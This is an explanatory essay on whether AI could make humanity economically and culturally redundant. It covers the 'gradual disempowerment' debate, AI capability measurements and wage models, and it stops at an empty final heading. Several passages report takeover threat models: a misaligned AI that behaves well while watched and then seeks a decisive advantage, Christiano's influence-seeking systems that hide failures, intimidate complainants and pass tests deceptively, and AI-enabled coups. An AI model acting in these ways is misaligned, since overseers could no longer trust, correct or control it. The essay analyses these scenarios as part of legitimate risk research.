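# Could humanity become economically and culturally redundant to AI?

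## What does it mean for humanity to become redundant?

Human redundancy is a possible long-run effect of artificial intelligence (AI) in which the economy, the state, science and the arts would run at least as well without human work or thought as with it. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers discuss it mainly because of its possible consequences. People who contribute nothing that society needs might lose their influence over its direction, and some researchers think this loss would be permanent. Others expect that people would keep their votes, property and comforts but no longer have to work.

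Some decades from now, a country might be rich and have excellent public services, with AI systems doing the research, composing most of the music, running the firms and drafting the laws. Nobody would go hungry, elections would still be held, and anyone who liked painting or mathematics would have all day for it. But if most people came to dislike something about the country, such as how much land data centres occupy or a tax code no human can follow, they might have little power to change it. They could vote for a party that promised reform, but its ministers would need AI systems to explain the present code and write the new one. They could go on strike, but AI systems would keep everything running. A firm's directors could overrule its AI systems, but this might hurt the firm. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a board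 that tries this and sees the share price plummet because the systems had a far better strategy.

People in this country may still be in control. Perhaps the ministers get an honest answer, the new tax code passes and the data centres move. So far we know only that nobody needs these people's work, not whether anybody has to listen to them.

### Redundancy and disempowerment

Humanity would be redundant if society's systems no longer needed people in order to run. This differs from disempowerment, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines as people's loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. The paper, which gave the current debate its name, distinguishes a milder form of disempowerment from a severe one.

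In relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which the labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for human work, drifts towards zero. People still live comfortably on dividends, government transfers or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The economy grows fast, but more and more of that growth goes into computing infrastructure and into calculations that no human understands or has any use for. Someone looking only at incomes and growth rates would see nothing wrong, which is part of why Kulveit and colleagues worry about this outcome.

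In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable in an economy that is enormously rich on paper. Or a state that no longer depends on its citizens' cooperation might stop respecting their liberties. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside systems they neither understand nor influence. Such cattle are fed, so the comparison works only because losing basic freedoms is enough to count as absolute disempowerment.

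Redundancy does not logically imply disempowerment, and disempowerment can happen without redundancy. A retired couple living on a pension does no work that the economy needs, but has as many votes as any other couple. Slaves on a sugar plantation had almost no say in anything, even though the plantation depended on their work.

The cases of pensioners and slaves don't show that the worry is confused, because neither is much of a guide to a society that needs none of its members. No such society has ever existed. Pensioners live among workers, many of whom are their children and nearly all of whom expect to grow old, and a government that stripped pensioners of their rights would face opposition from those workers. Slave owners needed overseers and soldiers, and had to fear revolt. Kulveit and colleagues stress that economies and states, even when they did abhorrent things, always relied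 on people. This reliance, they write, left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

The debate is about whether redundancy would lead to disempowerment. Someone can consistently believe that AI will end up doing all the work and that nothing bad will follow. Someone who thinks full redundancy is a century away can also consistently worry now, because people could lose a lot of influence while they still do a lot of the work.

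Kulveit and colleagues go further and call the end of the process an existential catastrophe. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term, it covers human extinction and any event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. By this definition, a world where billions of people live pleasantly for a million years can be a catastrophe if they have permanently lost the ability to change its course. Kulveit and colleagues count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose. They also think extinction is plausible, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources by global standards and someone or something else might have a use for those resources.

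Readers may reasonably object to using "disempowerment" for both extinction and a comfortable retirement. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying that some versions could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems managing a society of happy people, and that humanity might even decide one day to leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. Its concern is a handover that nobody intended and few people would endorse. Even people who agree on the forecast could disagree about how bad the comfortable version would be, because that depends on their values.

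### How this differs from a takeover or a coup

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk has dealt with a faster process, in which people lose control at a particular time and to a particular opponent. In the standard story, a powerful AI system has goals its developers did not intend, behaves well while they are watching, and then tries to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody can stop it.

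Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a stepwise and eventually irreversible loss of human influence. It could happen even if AI systems are aligned, in the narrow sense that they do what their developers or users intend, and even if their abilities improve steadily, with no sudden jump. Firms, ministries and private individuals would hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and those who held back would fall behind. Much AI safety research aims to make sure that AI systems are honest and follow instructions. Success there would make an AI takeover much less likely, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. It might even speed up the handover, though they don't say this, since people delegate more readily to systems they trust.

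A coup by people using AI is different again. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to obey and officials to turn up for work, and many attempts fail because they refuse. If AI systems could replace both, a head of government or the head of an AI company might need very few accomplices. Tom Davidson, a researcher whom 80,000 Hours interviewed on the subject, has argued that a tiny group could take power this way. That would be an extreme case of power concentration, in which a few people gain control over the rest. Kulveit and colleagues note that the economic debate has often focused on power concentration, and they ask readers to also consider that AI systems might gain power at the expense of humans generally.

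Humanity gradually becoming redundant can look like a deliberate power grab in the early years. 80,000 Hours describes a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat human traders, and politicians who win elections with the help of AI advisers. These early adopters gain power, and their success persuades competitors to copy them. Officials discover only later that they don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. At that stage the people at the top are losing influence too, unlike someone who had successfully plotted to seize power.

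One of these dangers could make another more likely. A country whose army needs no soldiers is an easier target for a coup, and a population that has given up running its own institutions would find it hard to resist an AI system with hostile goals. 80,000 Hours finds it hard to separate gradual disempowerment from the risk of power-seeking AI, and is very uncertain how likely the gradual scenarios are.

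### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied the theory of natural selection, published four years earlier, to steam engines and clocks, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Humans would one day stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. Butler thought they would probably be better off, because the machines would still depend on people and so would treat them kindly. He then called for the destruction of every machine. The letter is partly a joke, but it describes relative disempowerment fairly well, and its one reassurance is that people would not be redundant.

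E. M. Forster's 1909 short story "The Machine Stops" describes a disaster that involves no malice. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When it begins to fail, its users complain to a committee and then get used to the faults, and they die when it stops.

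In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour could be displaced as horses were in farming, where tractors first reduced their role and then ended it. The comparison is a strong argument about redundancy, because no law of economics guaranteed the horses new work. It is a weaker argument about power, because people, unlike horses, can vote and own the machines that replace them.

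Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the theme to a wide readership in 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine. The passage most relevant here is one Joy quoted, with evident discomfort, from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski suggested that people might drift into depending on machines so heavily that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, and that switching the machines off would then amount to suicide. Joy himself worried more about technologies that can copy themselves, and urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research voluntarily.

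Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks included the slow version in a category called "whimpers", in which humanity's potential or core values wear away over a long period. Kulveit and colleagues note that he considered such risks a present concern despite their slowness, because near-term choices might determine whether humanity goes down that path at all. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a civilisation that keeps growing while competition removes consciousness from it, until it has technological marvels but nobody to enjoy them. He called it a "Disneyland with no children". This is a bleaker prospect than disempowerment alone, and it depends on the further assumption that the machines would have no experiences.

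Others wrote about parts of the problem over the next decade. In 2019, for example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano outlined a catastrophe that unfolds slowly. The 2025 paper combined these ideas into a single argument about the economy, culture and the state. By October 2026 the phrase had reached American network news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

### How capable AI is in December 2026

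AI now matches skilled people at some work and falls well short of them at other work. The best-known measure of its ability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than a person needs.

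METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, a result published in August 2025. In May 2026 METR added a warning to the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. On METR's original plot the horizon had doubled every four months. This doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When a blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human timings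 in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

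A horizon of 8 hours, a full working day, does not mean that AI can do every job. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an employee who knows it. METR adds that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score. The models did worse when METR tested their judgement by having them design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In a test closer to ordinary employment, the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

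## How is redundancy supposed to lead to loss of power?

Redundancy by itself takes away nobody's vote or property, so it takes an argument to show that people would lose power as well. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest one. They make six claims, of which five serve as premises and the sixth as the conclusion:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems shape our collective future, and at present they broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they always will.
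2. Two things keep these systems serving people. One is deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems need human work and thought in order to function.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these weaken, and the systems might drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, which would make the outcomes worse.
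5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. Therefore, if the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They might even be unable to keep themselves alive.

In Premise 1, Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the systems satisfy people's preferences to some degree. They don't claim that present societies are just, and they point out that markets still support human trafficking.

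The other claims are cautious too. Premise 3 contains a "might" and the conclusion an "if", so someone could accept all six and still expect the systems to stay roughly as they are. To make the conclusion frightening, Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain why people would hand over so much and why they wouldn't take it back.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee to explain premise 2. Anyone with a little money in a rich country can reliably buy one. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas make this possible, mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay because she does useful work too. Most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour makes up about 60%, a share that has barely changed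 in a century.

The customer and the baristas have some explicit control, meaning they can deliberately influence what happens. She can boycott a chain that mistreats its growers, they can strike, and all of them can vote for stricter food safety rules. But nobody had to campaign to get the chain to sell coffee. It sells what she likes because it wants her to spend her wages there, and it treats its baristas tolerably because it needs their work. Both are examples of implicit alignment, the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they depend on people to function.

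If machines grow, ship and brew the coffee, a strike achieves nothing. A boycott achieves less than it did, because customers without wages have less money to withhold. An industry that once struggled to recruit because people thought it harmful can use AI workers instead. The two safeguards are therefore less separate than premise 2 suggests, because much explicit control works only while the people exercising it are needed. The main exception is voting, which doesn't formally depend on voters being needed.

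Implicit alignment is hard to notice because it has always been present. The news covers elections and strikes, but not the fact that companies pay their workers enough to eat. The premise is also hard to test, because every economy so far has needed workers. The closest thing to a test is rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on their citizens' work, but even they need soldiers and clerks.

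### Why people would hand over control

The argument relies mainly on competition. A firm whose managers check every AI decision about investments and suppliers moves more slowly than a rival that lets the AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect the cautious firm to fall behind, perhaps so far that it can't survive. Competition therefore pushes firms to hand over authority to AI as well as labour. A firm might gladly keep its human directors if they only cost money, but it will be less willing if they also slow everything down.

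AI is also easy to copy. A human engineer takes years to train and can't be copied, but a company with enough compute (the computing resources that run AI systems) can run a thousand copies of a good AI engineer around the clock. This gives investors a reason to prefer businesses built on AI even where human engineers are just as good.

The law adds to this advantage. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, and the state taxes what workers earn. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI faced few equivalent costs. A government could change this more easily than the other forces, by taxing AI or taxing work less, though it would have to keep up with the technology.

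Finally, people stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. A teenager who believes that AI will soon do all translation has little reason to study Portuguese, and a translation agency has little reason to train her. Ten years later there are fewer good translators, so customers need the AI more. This can happen even if the teenager was wrong about how good the AI would be.

### Why the economy, the state and culture might fail together

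We would normally expect these systems to correct one another, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also carry harmful influence. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies have a similar interest in weaker regulation, and if they get it, they will have more money to spend on further campaigns.

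Trying to repair one system can also weaken another. If AI ended most wages in a country, the government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Nobody would go hungry, but the government would no longer depend on taxes from citizens' work, which had given it a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. Citizens would lose leverage over the state, and it would gain leverage over them because it could cut the payment or attach conditions to it. Workers who fall out with their government can usually still earn a living, but these citizens would have no other income.

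This is burden shifting: protecting people in one system by relying more on another, which then becomes the weak point. It can happen several times in a row. Citizens might demand a more direct democracy so that they can hold the government to its promise. The result would then depend heavily on how they form their opinions, when AI systems may produce most of what they read and watch. The government could regulate that material, but then it would be deciding what its own critics may publish.

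A guaranteed income doesn't by itself preserve people's influence, but that isn't an argument against redistribution. Without it, people in this country would be poorer and no more powerful.

Davidson (2025) points to a gap in this argument in a discussion of his post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asking why three systems that start out serving people fairly well wouldn't help to keep one another that way. The same connections that let failure spread between systems could also let a healthy system correct a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues could best reply that the incentives to adopt AI act on all three systems at once, so there may be no healthy system left to correct the others. How convincing this reply is depends on how strong those incentives are.

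### Two earlier versions

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which one works. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. AI trained by trial and error would therefore make people much better at persuading Bob than at helping him decide.

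In Christiano's scenario, this happens across society. For example, a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and reported crime. Eventually the AI does so by hiding the force's failures and intimidating the people who complain. For a while, officials notice such problems and choose better measures. Later, choosing measures becomes too complicated for officials, so they hand the job to AI systems that again pursue something measurable. People get richer for a time, and even experts disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

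The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a strong incentive to do so. Testing for good behaviour may not weed out such a system, because it can behave well during the test. These systems might be useful and polite until a war or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover if many of them failed at once. People might also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that it isn't carried out.

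Christiano attributes both halves to a failure to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI to try to do what its operators want. In the version by Kulveit and colleagues, citizens could lose influence even if a police AI did just what the police department wanted, because the department would no longer need their cooperation.

In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story in which nobody in particular is to blame. They compare it to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage.

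The story begins with software that helps managers, who soon find that it can do nearly all of their work. Fully automated companies are faster, and they prefer to deal with other fast companies. Firms that keep people fall behind and close. Most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance, and living standards rise in almost every country. Eventually automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight, together with robot factories, can supply one another with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this a "production web", which needs nothing from people, though it still sells them cheap goods.

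Each company pursues a mix of profit, size, market share and status, goals its software learned by imitating human business leaders. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone is sure they aren't serving it, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it, while farmland, drinking water and even oxygen run short. In the best ending Critch and Russell offer, the web is shut down, and decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine follow.

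In Critch and Russell's story, a group of industries must be able to run with no human input, and the companies' goals must depart from what is good for people. The 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require industries to run without people, who could lose most of their influence even in an economy that still sold them nearly everything it made. In Critch and Russell's story, humans simply fail to agree on when to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain that failure by arguing that the state and public opinion would be weakening at the same time. Their argument assumes less about the machines than Critch and Russell's does, but more about the weakness of institutions.

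### Is competition strong enough?

In all of these accounts, people give up control partly because rivals who do so get ahead. But people also have a strong interest in keeping control, which competition has to overcome.

In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe examined how far technology and competition determine what societies do. Kulveit and colleagues summarise it as arguing that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and temporarily. Japan's rulers, for instance, were able to keep out most foreign trade for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. By the same reasoning, a country that insisted on human judges and managers might do well for decades, as long as no stronger rival put pressure on it.

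Kulveit and colleagues also quote Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, who argued in 2024 that competition between states strongly affects how well they treat people. A technology that seems beneficial can make people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones. Under competition, MacInnes and co-authors write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

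The premise is too strong for companies within a single country. Governments banned child labour even though it was cheap, and because the ban applied to every factory, none lost out to a domestic rival by obeying it. States have no government above them, so the premise is more convincing for armies and whole economies than for coffee chains. It is weaker when there are fewer competitors, because three leading powers could reach an agreement more easily than thirty.

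Even fierce competition might not reward people for giving up everything. Davidson points out that someone could let AI systems make as much money as possible, with no supervision, and still keep the proceeds. Competition would force this person to stop making business decisions, but it wouldn't obviously force them to give up ownership of the business. This leaves open whether income from capital would preserve any real influence.

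### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He accepts that most people could lose their influence, but he finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies, who might number only a few dozen, would lose theirs. If AI is aligned, they can have honest and extremely capable advisers to warn them of what is coming. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to reward cooperation and punish cheating. His rough guess, from notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

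Davidson also tries to make the strongest case against his own view. In one version, AI developers know how to make honest AI but stop selling it because customers prefer to be flattered. Governments want AI that justifies their policies. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing, for example that AI deserves to inherit the world. Rival states can't agree to stop because neither will let the other's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify that it would keep its promise. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because a company's own employees would have strong reasons to want the truth.

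Jan Kulveit, the paper's joint first author, replied in the post's comments that the scenario needs neither misalignment nor power concentration if "aligned" has its common meaning of doing what the developer wants and approves. He agrees that the scenario depends on misalignment if "aligned" means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. A developer can sell a useful product without meeting that more ambitious standard.

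Kulveit expects a government's aligned AI systems to obey the government as an institution, rather than the person nominally in charge of it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but today he has hardly any say. If the AI systems instead obeyed the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, which Kulveit thinks both the state and its citizens would resist.

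Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power so gently. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that the AI had stopped answering to them and then change its goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

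One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested in the same discussion that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI systems are then free to do anything. Anyone who refused might lose out to those who accepted. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do that.

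Kulveit is right that an AI following instructions doesn't settle whose instructions count. But in his example, a monarch lost power to Parliament and officials, who were also human, so it doesn't show everyone inside an institution losing control of it. Davidson's objection is therefore strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most people would. The difference may not matter much to people who have no influence, even if three hundred others still have some.

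The argument depends most heavily on these premises:

- **Dependence on people is what mainly keeps institutions serving them.** If laws, elections and habits would do so without it, redundancy is much less dangerous.
- **Competition rewards giving up control as well as work.** It must also go on doing so after people have noticed the danger, and in spite of any agreements they make.
- **The economy, the state and culture weaken together.** A single healthy system might otherwise be enough to repair the other two.
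- **Those at the top lose control too, even of AI that does what its developers want.** Without this premise the argument can still end in power concentration, but not in the disempowerment of everyone.
- **People can't get their influence back.** Kulveit and colleagues need this to call the outcome an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from influence having declined.

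## Would people still earn a living once machines can do all work?

People might still earn wages in an economy that no longer needed their work. Whether they could live on those wages would depend on how many jobs there were and how much they paid. A fall in the share of national income that goes to workers wouldn't by itself prove that workers were getting poorer.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell explains how wages could rise even while the owners of machines came to collect nearly all income. He uses Italy as a comparison. Italians earn a small share of the world's income because most of the world's people and machines are elsewhere. This doesn't make Italians poor, and their wages are higher than they would be if Italy were alone in the world.

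*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy close to full automation. Workers' total income can shrink because few jobs remain, even while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay would then be a misleading measure of how well people can earn a living, because it excludes those without work.

### What a worker is worth when compute can do the job

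In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI usually means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, but Restrepo uses it to mean that machines could do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, given enough compute. He includes even therapy, reasoning that enough compute might make up for the missing human touch. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

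Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing, and if the supply of that work doesn't increase, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, doing science and defending the country. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming exorbitantly expensive. Restrepo suggests that this kind includes literature, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

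Machines would eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people farmed. Other industries would grow with the supply of compute, but the number of farmers wouldn't, so food would become ever more expensive relative to everything else. At some point it would become profitable to use compute for farming, however much compute that took. People could still farm alongside the machines, but the number of farmers would no longer limit economic growth.

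This changes what a worker contributes. Today workers and machines mostly need each other, so a better machine often makes its operator more valuable. After machines have taken on all the bottleneck work, a worker simply adds to what compute already produces. If all work is a bottleneck, which is the simplest case, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. Someone whose work would take two units to replace earns 2A. Nobody would pay more, because they could buy the compute instead. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise their employers would automate the work.

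Suppose all human work is worth 10 units of compute. If machines supply another 10 units, workers earn 50% of all income. Their share falls to 10% when machines supply 90 units, and to 1% when they supply 990. The economy is fifty times larger in the last case than in the first, but the wage per unit of work and total wages are the same. The real numbers could be far more lopsided. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁸ for eight billion brains, and that the economy's compute might one day reach 10⁵⁴.

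Restrepo argues that AGI would not make labour redundant, because employers would still pay for it. But they would hardly need it. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working in such a world, "we would not be missed." In the last case above, a general strike would reduce output by 1%.

He also offers a proof that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If a small but representative group of them moved to a zone without AI, they would produce things in the old way and earn the old wages. A competitive economy already puts people where they produce most, so this move couldn't raise total output. The group must therefore have been producing, and earning, at least that much before it moved. The proof covers only workers' total earnings, so someone with a rare skill could still lose a lot on the day AI learned the last task that only people with that skill could do.

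Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers would benefit. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, they point out that his proof compares full automation with none. Workers today already live with a good deal of automation, and going the rest of the way might make them worse off. In the past, wages fell when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Restrepo also assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add, but Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI firms might become powerful enough to change that.

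They also object that compute and labour may not be the only scarce inputs. If the economy needs rare minerals, for example, people in the zone without AI have to bid against data centres for them, and workers there may no longer earn their old wages. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in this case, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could ever replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They don't think this is a serious problem for the model. Output can still grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other work, so AGI in Restrepo's demanding sense may not be necessary.

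Thompson and colleagues have stronger doubts about how soon this would happen. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can compensate, and between 2014 and 2023 they did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. But even when AI can do a job, it may cost more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already handle, which found that employing people would make financial sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

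### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often appeal to comparative advantage. Someone who is worse than everybody else at everything can still do useful work, because the better producers can't do everything at once. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, in which a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour if the AI works as a doctor and $2,000 if it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but using it there means giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the compute goes to engineering and the human doctor still has patients to treat.

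More plentiful compute doesn't refute this argument. Smith points out that a society with more AI is richer and so wants AI to do more. As long as compute is limited, using it for one purpose means not using it for another.

The example assumes that the patient is happy with the human doctor. Steve Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original essay, points out that few people would choose a human surgeon if the AI had a higher success rate. Explaining a task to a person might also take longer than having an AI do it. A low enough wage can make up for slow work, but not for a dead patient or a crashed delivery van. Newman's objections rule out some jobs, though probably not all.

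Even if everyone could find useful work, comparative advantage sets no minimum on what they would earn. The horses in Leontief's comparison still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but people found more profitable uses for the land under urban stables and the time spent looking after the animals.

People and data centres both need land and energy. Suppose an AI could do a person's daily work on one kilowatt-hour of electricity, using hardware that cost almost nothing. No employer would pay the person much more for that work than the price of a kilowatt-hour. But a day's food contains more than two kilowatt-hours of energy, and growing it takes land that could hold solar panels. The person would still have a comparative advantage in some work and could have a job, but the wage wouldn't buy enough food.

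Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that deploying AGI would be like adding an enormous number of workers to the labour market. If land or some other essential input can't grow with them, each additional worker adds less output than the one before, and wages fall. Something similar kept most people poor before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew faster than farming improved. But wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long then, because workers would starve and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. AI workers would remove this floor, because they could keep working for less than a human needs to survive.

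Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, as it did after the Industrial Revolution, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In early 2025 he guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. The argument about physical limits supports his pessimism about the very long run, but it is weak evidence about the next 20 years.

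Smith accepts that competition for energy and land could ruin people, but he thinks governments would prevent it. He now favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres may use. Newman replies that this argument relies on politics to keep people fed, whereas Smith's original argument relied on economics. On the new argument, people would need political influence at a time when their work gave them very little of it. Barnett stresses that low wages needn't mean poverty if people have other income.

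### Would people pay for the human touch?

Buyers often care who does the work, though the argument so far has assumed they don't. Part of the appeal of a live concert is that a person is playing, so a robot performance would be a different product even if every note were identical. Trammell calls such things human-intrinsic goods.

He begins with a case where a mild taste for them keeps the labour share high. Suppose a typical person's satisfaction, or utility, is

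u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods the person consumes and L is the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work can add at most 1, so people could live very well without any human work at all. But the number of machines can grow enormously, while there is never more than one worker per person. We can therefore hold L at 1 and let K rise.

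Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would bring. For machine-made goods this is 10e^−K, which soon becomes tiny as K grows. For human work it is e^−L, which stays at about 0.37. Multiplying price by quantity shows that at K = 1 people spend ten times as much on machine-made goods as on human work, so the labour share is about 9%. The share rises to 52% at K = 5 and 99% at K = 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that they would pay almost nothing for more, and nearly everyone with a job is a performer of some kind.

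Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because enjoying human work takes time that could be spent enjoying something else. If machines offered spectacular enough entertainment, people might skip a human concert even if the ticket were free, just as few commuters would accept a free ride on a slow and bumpy horse. He changes the formula so that each hour goes either to a human performance or to machine-made experiences, and people then spend no time on human performances once an hour of the machine-made experiences is more enjoyable. Appetite and space at home are also limited, so a meal cooked by a person, for example, would take the place of a tastier and healthier one made by machines.

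Things other than human work would also stay scarce. Natural beaches and historical artefacts are limited in number, and minerals could become a bottleneck. Mining accounts for 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6%. Other goods might keep their value however plentiful they became. For example, an army wants more weapons than its rival has, and a philanthropist may never run out of good causes.

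Finally, the formula treats machine-made goods as a single product that people get tired of. It leaves out new products, which AI would be able to invent as well as make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the formula to predict that singers would eventually earn nearly all income, because people want only so many horses, yurts and cheeses. That prediction would have missed later inventions such as cars and smartphones. In a more recent example from Trammell, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soft drink sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as new drinks appeared.

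The argument from time seems the most damaging, but it assumes that people would come to prefer the machine's version in almost every respect except who made it. Trammell admits they may not. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, although computers play far better.

A high labour share of income wouldn't guarantee most people a living, because a few stars might earn nearly all of that share. It also wouldn't restore workers' leverage, because hospitals and power stations would keep running even if every musician and footballer went on strike.

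### How far could the labour share fall?

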